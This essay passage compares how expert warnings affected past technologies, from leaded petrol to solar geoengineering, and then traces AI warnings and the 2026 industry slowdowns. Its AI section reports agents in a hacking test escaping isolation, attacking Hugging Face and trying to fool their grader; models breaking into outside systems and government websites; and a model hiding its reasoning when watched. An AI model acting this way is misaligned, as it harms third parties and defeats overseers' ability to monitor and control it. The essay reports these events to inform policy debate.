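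Potrykus replies that the approval rules lengthened even the technical delay. Regulators approve each insertion of DNA separately, and the tests cost millions, so a publicly funded team has to commit to one insertion early and nearly start again if it turns out badly. The rules were probably stricter because of the public fight over GM food, though no one has shown how much stricter.

The breeders applied for approval of a better version in 2017, so the Philippine regulators account directly for about four of the 21 years between the invention and the planting permit. Most of the rest went on getting the plant to work, under rules that made failure expensive. The 2024 ruling is a clearer case of opponents stopping the crop, since they brought the lawsuit. Vitamin A deficiency among the youngest Filipino children fell from about 40% in 2003 to 15% in 2008, before any farmer grew Golden Rice,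 while the government was handing out vitamin capsules. It had risen back to about 20% by 2013.

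## What the six cases share, and what surveys of many warnings show

The six cases compare as follows. Rivalry here means competition in which anyone who holds back expects a competitor to get ahead.

| Case | Who warned | Was the warning right? | What slowed, and for how long | Substitute | Visible accident | Rivalry | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | A government chemist and university scientists | Yes, though the harm was subtler than they expected | US sales, about a year; the phase-out came 50 years later | Ethanol and benzene blends, perhaps too scarce | Bayway refinery deaths, 1924 | Weak | The deaths for the halt, catalytic converters for much of the phase-out |
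| Atomic and hydrogen bombs | Physicists, many of whom had built them | Yes about an arms race; unclear whether restraint would have worked | Hydrogen bomb, three months at most; tests in the air, lastingly from 1963 | Underground tests, but none for the bomb itself | Fallout from the 1954 Pacific test | Intense | Engineering problems; the Cuban missile crisis |
| Nuclear power | Government researchers, outside scientists, industry engineers | Partly | US plants under construction, by an unknown amount; German reactors, for good | Coal and gas | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | Weak | Slower growth in demand and expensive borrowing |
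| Recombinant DNA | The biologists doing the work | Mostly a false alarm | Research, a seven-month halt and then about three slower years | Synthetic genes | None | Between laboratories | Technical difficulty |
| CFCs | Two university chemists | Yes, and the damage came faster than they expected | Spray cans from 1978; nearly all uses from 1987, lastingly | Cheap for spray cans, dearer for cooling | The ozone hole, 1985 | Between firms, until a treaty bound them all | DuPont's interest in selling substitutes |
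| Genetically modified (GM) crops | Two researchers, alongside campaigners | Food, a false alarm; wildlife, partly right | EU approvals, over five years; EU planting, to this day | Ordinary seed | None from the crops | Weak | Distrust after mad cow disease; national bans that came before the warnings |

Correct warnings were not much more effective than others. The critics of leaded petrol were right, but they won a halt of only about a year. Nobody has shown that GM food harms the people who eat it, yet European farmers grow almost no GM crops. CFCs are the only case in which a correct warning led to near-total withdrawal within about twenty years.

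The availability of substitutes explains more. Spray-can makers had butane, European food companies had ordinary soya, and the nuclear powers could move their tests underground. Opponents of the hydrogen bomb had no substitute that the generals would accept. Leaded petrol is the exception. Other anti-knock blends existed, but some of the firms with the most influence over engines and fuel owned the lead additive.

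Accidents came before most of the big changes in policy, though biologists paused their work without one. Rivalry looks like the best predictor that warnings will fail, but only one case, the bomb, involved rivalry at full strength. Even there, the rivals agreed to stop tests that each could detect from abroad.

Almost all the long delays were in adoption rather than in research or development. Warnings delayed the hydrogen bomb and halted some gene-splicing experiments for only a few months. The clearest exception is the steep fall in European field trials of GM crops, which happened partly because adoption was blocked.

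Six famous cases can suggest such patterns but can't show how common they are. People still argue about these six because something dramatic happened in each, so they may not be typical.

### How often public alarms prove true

In 1977, Edward Lawless published a larger collection of episodes in which the public had become alarmed about a technology. The sociologist Allan Mazur later examined 31 of them, all from 1948 to 1971, to see whether the danger had been real. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book in *Resources*, explains that he used old cases because scientists had learned a great deal since Lawless wrote and had changed their minds about many of the alarms.

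Mazur judged 18 of the 31 warnings (58%) valid. His collection included only warnings that became public controversies, so it was not a random sample of similar alarms. It would have left out William Mansfield Clark's 1922 letter about lead dust, which stayed inside the government. Even if the sample had been random, the true share of valid warnings could be anywhere from about 40% to 75%.

Mazur then looked for features that could have helped people at the time tell valid warnings from false ones. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution proved valid more than twice as often as those from officials or citizen advocates. Warnings that appeared on their own also proved valid more often than those that appeared amid other health scares. Media hype made no difference, so exaggerated newspaper coverage isn't a reason to dismiss a warning.

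The finding about sources may be partly circular, because later scientific opinion decides which warnings count as valid, and institutions that issued some of the warnings help shape that opinion. There are also large exceptions. Rachel Carson's attack on the insecticide DDT in *Silent Spring* (1962) was arguably the most important warning of the period. Resources points out that she wrote as a citizen and not from a research post, soon after a false alarm about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about the drug thalidomide. A cautious reader would have given her warning less credence on both of Mazur's tests.

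The later cases fit the rule about sources fairly well. Molina and Rowland's journal paper on CFCs was right, while Pusztai's claims about GM potatoes, which he broadcast before publishing, did not hold up. Losey's monarch study is a partial exception, since it appeared in a journal but the danger to the butterflies in the fields turned out to be small.

### Eighty-eight claims of needless regulation

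Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, put the number of false alarms far lower. They wrote for the European Environment Agency, whose earlier volume of case studies covered only warnings that governments wrongly ignored. The editors of that volume had asked industry for examples of the opposite mistake and received none they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation and accepted four of them as false alarms.

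A case had to pass two tests. First, regulators must have acted against a suspected risk with a ban, a restriction, a labelling rule or a similar measure. A decision to study the matter further did not count. Second, later evidence must have shown with at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. That phrase comes from a scale used by climate scientists, where it means a probability of 67% or more. The other 84 cases went into five categories.

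| Category | Cases | Why the case went there | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The hazard or the exposure was uncertain, or scientists disputed the evidence | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence of both a hazard and exposure to it | Loss of the ozone layer |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | People raised an alarm, but regulators did nothing | The measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
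| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics considered one danger and ignored others | Nuclear power |
| Risk trade-off | 6 | Acting against one risk would raise another | Nitrites, which may form carcinogens but prevent botulism in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | The case passed both tests | Saccharin |

The number of false alarms is small partly because the tests were so strict. Several of the 11 unregulated alarms, such as the autism scare, were plainly mistaken. If all 11 count as false alarms, the total rises to 15, or 17% of the list. If the 32 undecided cases also turn out to be harmless, it rises to 47, or 53%. The share could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 53%, depending on the definition of a false alarm and on evidence that nobody had in 2013.

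Hansen and Tickner's tests also made it easier to classify a risk as real than as imaginary. They required high confidence that there was no harm at all to call a risk imaginary, but only some harm to call it real. They classified acid rain as a real risk because it had damaged certain high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States, although most forests there were not known to be suffering. They classified GM organisms as undecided, but the National Academies review of 2016 would now justify moving at least the question of food safety out of that category.

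Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the full list so that anyone could try. They already disagree with Mazur. They credit seven of the 88 cases to his book, but they accept none of the seven as a false positive and count two, mercury in fish and the flavouring monosodium glutamate, as real risks.

They conclude that fear of false positives is no reason to avoid precaution. Their evidence shows that critics of regulation often chose poor examples, which is useful to know because people still repeat many of them. But they started from a list of complaints, mostly drawn from a few books, so four out of 88 is not the rate at which regulators make mistakes. Measuring that rate would require starting from a list of regulations.

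Only one of the four false positives, the alarm over food irradiation, held back a technology for long. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize in case corn blight returned, but the disease did not return in force. In 1976 the government vaccinated 40 million Americans against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and by mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. Saccharin got a warning label after tests in rats. Food irradiation kills germs with gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams. The US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after animal studies found fewer surviving offspring, and approved no new uses of irradiation until the early 1980s. Shoppers stayed wary after that, although the evidence of harm had not held up.

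### Whether a warning is true and whether it works

Neither survey measured delay, and the definition in the second one leaves some of it out. Britain never restricted the MMR vaccine, yet vaccination rates there fell because parents were frightened. Hansen and Tickner also treat the alarm over fluoride in drinking water as unregulated. But according to Mazur (1996), in *Why Do We Worry About Trace Poisons?*, American towns that voted on adding fluoride to prevent tooth decay usually rejected it, as a regulator might have done.

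Mazur is fairer to the opponents of fluoride than most writers, and his account shows that a warning can be reasonable when people issue it and still turn out to be wrong. The US Public Health Service began a ten-year experiment in 1945 and meant to wait for the results, but enthusiastic dentists pushed it into promoting fluoride long before the ten years were up. Mazur thinks regulators would reject the proposal today if they had only the evidence of 1951. By the 1990s scientists could make a better case that the dose was safe.

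By contrast, the medical use of radiation kept growing after an expert warning. Between 1917 and 1924 about 800 young women in New Jersey painted watch dials with radium and shaped the brushes with their tongues. By 1931 eighteen of them had died. Harrison Martland, who studied them, warned that ten millionths of a gram of radium in the skeleton could kill. The dial factories changed their methods, but doctors used X-rays more and more, even for acne and swollen tonsils. Mazur himself had his tonsils shrunk with X-rays in 1944, a treatment that doctors later linked to thyroid cancer. Doctors carried on partly because Martland aimed his warning at quacks who sold radioactive water, not at his own colleagues.

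| | Slowed the technology | Hardly slowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning right | CFCs; nuclear tests in the air | Leaded petrol until the 1970s; the hydrogen bomb; medical X-rays |
| Warning mistaken | Food irradiation; fluoridation; GM food in Europe | GM food in the United States |

Defenders of warnings tend to take their examples from the top row, and critics of precaution tend to take theirs from the bottom left. The bottom right is probably much fuller than it looks, because mistaken warnings that changed nothing give historians little to write about. As a result, collections of cases make false alarms seem more harmful, on average, than they are.

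### Technologies that people never built

Lists of failed restraint have a similar gap, according to *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance. People remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop, but few remember the ten-gigaton bomb Edward Teller wanted, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, because it was never built. Maas adds that when a state abandons a technology, people tend to assume it would never have worked. Both habits make restraint look rarer than it was.

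To correct this, Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though he says many still need much more analysis. They include radiological weapons, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up, nuclear-powered aircraft, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered.

Maas is probably right that people overlook many cases of restraint, but his list contains little about expert warnings. None of his six explanations for long delays in development is a warning. Weavers did without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because nobody thought of it. English sawyers left mechanical sawmills alone for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Some of the explanations are also doubtful. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine,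 but the batteries held so little energy that electric cars would probably have lost anyway. Concern about risk appears mainly in the cases of abandoned weapons and aircraft, usually alongside cost or treaty obligations.

AI Impacts uses a narrower test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It looks for cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of the harm to others. The researchers search for promising examples and then study them, so by design they find restraint. This can show that restraint happens, and perhaps how, but not how often it happens when people want it. To estimate that, they would also need cases in which people had the same worries and went ahead.

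By October 2023, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* included three finished studies, on nuclear power, vaccine challenge trials and solar geoengineering. It listed CFCs and GM crops as plausible cases that nobody had yet investigated.

In a challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and then infect them on purpose. This can be a much faster way to show whether the vaccine works than waiting for people to catch the disease. AI Impacts estimates that not using such trials against COVID-19 led to between 100,000 and a million deaths and cost $1 trillion to $10 trillion. It blames the ethics boards that American law has required since 1974. A board that approves a trial is held responsible for anyone the trial harms, but not for people who die while a vaccine is delayed.

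The argument about incentives is convincing, but the estimate is much less certain. It holds only if challenge trials in 2020 would have brought vaccines forward by months, even though companies would still have needed factories and safety data from thousands of people. The restraint was also partial. Asimov Press's *Deliberate Dysentery* describes challenge trials as standard practice for testing vaccines against malaria, dengue and yellow fever. Researchers also ran them for COVID-19, but only after regulators had authorised the first vaccines. *Assessing the risks of current COVID-19 challenge trials systematically* concludes that the risks were clearly acceptable for the people eligible to take part. In November 2025, Lindert, Mann and colleagues reported a challenge trial of a flu vaccine of the same general type as the main COVID-19 ones, in *Human Challenge Trial of a Nucleoside-Modified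 Messenger Ribonucleic Acid Influenza Vaccine*.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering is the best candidate for a technology whose development experts held back for decades. The most discussed version would imitate large volcanic eruptions by using aircraft to release a gas or fine particles into the stratosphere, where the haze would reflect a little sunlight back into space. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the Earth's surface by 0.2 to 0.6°C in the following year, according to *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (Poulin, 2026).

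No country has tried it, though AI Impacts estimates that it would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. The estimate also includes up to about $100 billion a year in side effects, such as lower solar power output. Even with the lowest benefits and highest costs, the benefits would be about nine times the costs.

Scientists had proposed the idea by 1974, but until 2006 they published only one or two papers a year on it, because most of their colleagues thought that even discussing it was dangerous. They feared, among other things, that governments would stop cutting emissions. Then Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland for work on ozone, argued for research, and by 2009 more than 50 papers were appearing each year. Some of the earlier silence was because few governments treated global warming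 as urgent before the late 1980s. But the taboo must have mattered too, because the number of papers rose so quickly after Crutzen spoke up.

Opponents then concentrated on outdoor experiments. In 2015, Harvard researchers began planning to release chalk particles from a balloon. They called off a test flight over Sweden after Indigenous and environmental groups objected, and ended the project in 2024. That year the city council of Alameda, California, voted unanimously to stop a test that sprayed salt particles from an old aircraft carrier to brighten clouds. The council had learned of the test from *The New York Times*.

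By late 2026 the restraint had weakened but not collapsed. A British government agency is funding 26 projects between 2026 and 2029, possibly including a few small outdoor experiments. In October 2026 more than 250 people attended a summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik, which Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes as a hesitant coming-out for the field. *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the European Union is spending €35 million on ways to detect whether anyone else has started geoengineering. Governments have not agreed on any rules. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) counts two resolutions proposed at the UN Environment Assembly, neither of them adopted.

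Some of the newest opposition has little to do with expert warnings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* reports that legislators in 29 American states introduced 70 bills in their latest sessions to ban or restrict climate intervention or weather modification, one of which became law. Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida now have bans. The federation, which favours research, attributes the bills largely to the false belief that aircraft are already spraying the public with chemicals.

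Nobody can yet say whether the experts' warning was right. In climate models, the method consistently cools the planet. It also changes rainfall, but which regions get wetter or drier varies from model to model. Stopping suddenly after decades of use would cause very fast warming. AI Impacts considers these risks much smaller than those of letting climate change continue. The UN Environment Programme concluded in September 2026 that current evidence does not support the technology as a viable response. Both judgments could be right, because a method can be better than unchecked warming and still be too poorly understood to use.

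Opposition also can't be the whole reason that nobody has used it. The *SAI Research Roadmap* from Reflective, an organisation that promotes this research, sets out three phases of work before monitored cooling begins, lasting two to three years, four to eight years and four to eleven years. If they run one after another, even a well-funded programme that started now would need 10 to 22 years. The taboo delayed the start of that work, whether the delay was harmful or beneficial.

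Until recently, hardly anyone stood to make money from geoengineering, which made it easier to leave alone than leaded petrol or CFCs. That has begun to change. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, sells "cooling credits" and releases sulphur dioxide from balloons. It had reported releasing 0.1 tons by 2025, compared with roughly 15 million tons from Pinatubo. Its revenue in November 2026 was $10,328, according to Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026). Stardust, an Israeli-American company, is a more serious venture. Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026) reports that it has raised $75 million and hopes to sell its reflective particles to governments. The Argentine newspaper La Capital's *Una empresa ofrece salvar al planeta del calentamiento global* reports that the company has tested the particles only in the laboratory.

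## Warnings about AI since 2014 and what followed them

Geoengineering was easy to leave alone while nobody could sell it, but AI companies have had eager investors almost from the start. Some of the people who warned most strongly about AI went on to run these companies.

The worry predates the AI companies. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in *Science* that a machine might pursue the goal its makers had given it in ways they had not intended, and too fast for them to step in. He wanted people to choose these goals more carefully but did not ask anyone to stop building such machines. Computers were not yet powerful enough to show whether he was right.

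### Public statements, 2014 to 2025

The modern warnings began in 2014. In May, Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two other physicists wrote a newspaper article about machines smarter than people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in July, and in August Elon Musk called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Most of the organised statements that followed came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit.

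| Date | Who signed | What they asked for | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | AI researchers, Hawking, Musk | More research on keeping AI safe and useful | $10 million from Musk for grants |
| July 2015 | AI and robotics researchers | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons | UN talks, with no treaty ten years later |
| March 2023 | Over 30,000 people, including Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio | A pause of at least six months in training systems stronger than GPT-4 | No laboratory announced one |
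| May 2023 | Hundreds of researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Treating extinction from AI as a priority like pandemics and nuclear war | Voluntary company policies, summits, and a US executive order that Trump revoked |
| October 2025 | Over 100,000 people, but not the heads of the largest AI companies | A ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public wants it | No ban |

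The March 2023 letter looks most like a test of whether warnings slow adoption, because it called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause. It probably didn't change any laboratory's schedule. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but OpenAI had only just released GPT-4, and he also said the letter lacked technical nuance. By May, Google was training a rival model, Gemini.

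Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks the six-month pause would have achieved little anyway. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their safety would have been like researching human psychology with experiments on bacteria. This is a fair point about laboratory research but a weaker reply to the letter, which called for using the six months to write shared safety rules that outsiders would audit. Amodei himself proposed outside evaluators in 2026, and work on designing that system could have started without stronger models.

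The May 2023 statement was a single sentence that called for no specific action, which is partly why so many executives could sign it. Among the results was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published that September, which promised stricter safeguards as the company's models became more dangerous. Other companies wrote similar policies. These policies were voluntary and proved easy to loosen. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic had promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before it reached the third. In May 2025 Anthropic released a third-level model without the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth. The company called the 2023 policy outdated and said it had since defined capability thresholds for the fourth level. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, notes that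 OpenAI's 2025 rules allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

### Did the early warnings speed AI up?

In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That May he emailed Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In December he, Musk and others founded OpenAI, with $1 billion in pledges.

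This is unusually direct evidence. A man who feared the technology concluded that others would build it regardless, and his fear became his reason to build it. The physicists who urged governments in 1939 to start work on the atomic bomb reasoned in much the same way.

Several AI companies besides OpenAI have ties to people who warned about AI. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an important early investor, through a conference that the institute now called MIRI organised. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 partly over safety, and much of the company's early money came from investors who worried about AI risk. Musk signed the pause letter in the same month that he incorporated his own AI company, xAI. In 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and the best-known person warning of AI catastrophe, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". (AGI, or artificial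 general intelligence, means AI that matches people in all areas.) Altman may have been teasing him, but he gave the early funding of DeepMind and the decision to start OpenAI as reasons.

Safety research also contributed to the adoption of AI. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way of training models on people's judgments of the models' answers, partly as a step towards making AI do what people want. OpenAI then used this method to turn a hard-to-steer text generator into ChatGPT.

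On the other hand, the field was already moving quickly. A neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, and Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, before most of the warnings. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Somebody would have built large chatbots without OpenAI, but it is harder to say when, because Google had one by 2021 and did not offer it to the public until ChatGPT had become very popular.

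So the claim is probably true, but nobody knows how large the effect was. If OpenAI's founding brought the chatbot race forward by even a year, that is almost nine times as long as Anthropic's current six-week delay of its next model, which applies to only one company. Altman might also have started an AI company without reading Bostrom, since ordinary ambition was common in the field.

### July and August 2026: the Hugging Face incident

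Before 2026, hardly any AI company had publicly paused its training over safety. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using about 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that were supposed to work in isolation. La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* (2026) reports that the agents found an unauthorised way to communicate. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and also looked for ways to fool the system that graded them.

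Later that month Anthropic revealed that three of its own models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, according to AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026). Employees of AI companies then petitioned the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. Stanciuc (2026) reports 1,134 signatories in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*.

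On 18 August OpenAI announced that, in response, it had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, for two weeks on the models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. ANI's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* quotes the company's two reasons, which were the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which OpenAI's own rules require stronger safeguards before development continues. OpenAI was also building a system to alert a human within 30 minutes when a model's reasoning looked suspicious. AFP reports that this would take 20% more computing power.

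Astra came out on 3 September, 16 days later. Rodriguez says that about half the time Astra could detect that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they could not judge whether Astra was safe.

### September 2026

On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that no laboratory had solved AI alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become more common (Mint, *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*). The same day, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day its people worked (Constantin 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*).

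Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought their safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure on it, though he did not call it fake, and that he said private companies should not be making this decision alone. He suggested agreements between rivals to slow down, or a temporary ban on some advances (Yeni Şafak, *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (Associated Press, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026).

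Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and did not resign, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The day after Coxon's announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

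Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind since 2023. AI had begun to help build its own successors, which he said had sped up progress drastically since the summer, and the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He did not ask for a halt, and thought that gaining even a year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps:

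1. Independent evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance. Some of this could break competition law, so it needs government help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

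Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, while Musk wrote that Amodei was right (Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026)). Neither man endorsed the whole plan (Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed an industry-wide slowdown, saying that Meta had delayed an AI agent over safety without demanding that its rivals do the same. By contrast, the AI researcher David Krueger told The Indian Express that regulation was not enough and called for an immediate and indefinite international moratorium.

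President Trump rejected the idea the next day in Ireland. He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but said those raising the subject were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that the United States had to stay ahead of China.

China objected for the opposite reason. The Global Times, a state newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and shut the country out of global rule-making (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The complaint had some basis. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, explains that Amodei also wants tighter limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so China would have been joining a slowdown designed to keep it behind. By November the two governments were at least talking. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports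 that after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details.

OpenAI paused for a second time on 28 September, when it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had earlier disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", because it had become more persistent at finishing tasks and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on the market by November.

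### 30 November and after

Amodei's second essay came out eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The company postponed its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would extend the delay if its safety work was not good enough by then. Anthropic had moved more than 100 extra employees to safety and security and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had also paused the release of new frontier models to the general public (Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

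The new idea was the 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve its successors, with an exemption for safety research. Amodei called the wait an experiment and recommended 60 to 90 days in the same essay (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

He also asked Congress for laws requiring risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators and limits on both self-improvement and the pace of development. The laws would let regulators block a model's training as well as its sale. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI blogger thezvi supports most of this but doubts that the audits would have much force. He says the companies have already given evaluators less access than employees have, because evaluators might see trade secrets.

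Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. On the adoption curve, Anthropic's postponement is a halt, its waiting period is a drag, and OpenAI's proposal is a ceiling. Nobody has yet explained how to measure where that ceiling would be.

Measurement is a problem for any speed limit. The simplest version would cap the computing power used to train a model, which Rodriguez compares to limiting a car's fuel and hoping that nobody builds a better engine. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had already contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. He also wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took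 less than 10²⁶ operations to train, the level at which the 2023 executive order would have required a company to report to the government.

### Were the warnings right?

Nobody knows whether the warnings about human extinction are right. A decade without a catastrophe wouldn't refute Hubinger, who gave a figure of "more than 10%" and so presumably thinks survival is more likely. Amodei's forecast about a swarm taking over the internet is easier to check because its twelve-month window ends in September 2027. But the forecast is conditional, since he describes what a swarm could do if companies fail to act.

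Some earlier warnings were plainly too strong, including OpenAI's warning about its language model GPT-2. In 2019 the company, where Amodei was then research director, held back the largest version for fear that people would use it for spam and propaganda. The delay did little harm, and OpenAI released the full model about nine months later, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse".

Wiener's narrower warning has held up much better. Some of the agents in OpenAI's test, whose goal was a high grade, tried to get it by attacking the grader. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The next such incident may be harder to catch. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

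### Adoption kept growing

The warnings have not visibly slowed the spread of AI. More than a billion people use it. Amodei wrote in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that AI models had gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. At his own company, Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code in September, according to Infobae's report on the company's stock-market filing (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026).

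Growth in AI chip sales slowed just after the two famous statements of 2023, but the statements do not explain the slowdown. The research group Epoch AI estimates, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. No government or company rationed chips in response to the statements, sixfold growth is very hard to sustain once the starting amount is large, and chip factories take years to build.

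The laws regulate developers, not users. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time, and from 2028 it will be the first to require yearly independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws could raise costs slightly for a few very rich companies, but they do not stop anyone from training or using a model.

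AI looks like the reverse of genetically modified food in Europe, because the few delays so far have all been in development or in the release of the newest models.

### How large are the delays?

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of its Mythos model | February to June 2026 |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models it meant to release | Two weeks, summer 2026 |
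| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | A few weeks or more, from August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models | From September, until it was "confident" in added safeguards |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days |

Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. He is right by that measure, since six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, but the delay looks smaller next to the speed of the work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as they would without it. A company moving at twice its old speed could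 stop all progress for six weeks and still make about 1.8 years' worth of the old progress in a year. Anthropic delayed only one stage of one model, while other research went on.

The 14-day wait has even less effect at present, because Anthropic's researchers can still use the previous model during it. If a new model makes research s times as fast as the old one did, then in a wait of w days they do work that would take w/s days with the new model, so they lose w × (1 − 1/s) days. If s is 1.5, which is generous given METR's estimate for all of AI's help together, they lose less than five days in a 14-day wait. They would lose 20 to 30 days in a wait of 60 to 90.

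This arithmetic changes if AI gets much better at research. When s is very large, the delay approaches the full w days, and no model can start improving its successors until at least w days after its training. A 14-day wait would still allow up to 26 generations in a year, whereas a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow four to six. The rule has little effect now but would start to matter in the situation Amodei fears. That is a good design, but only if the wait is something like 60 to 90 days.

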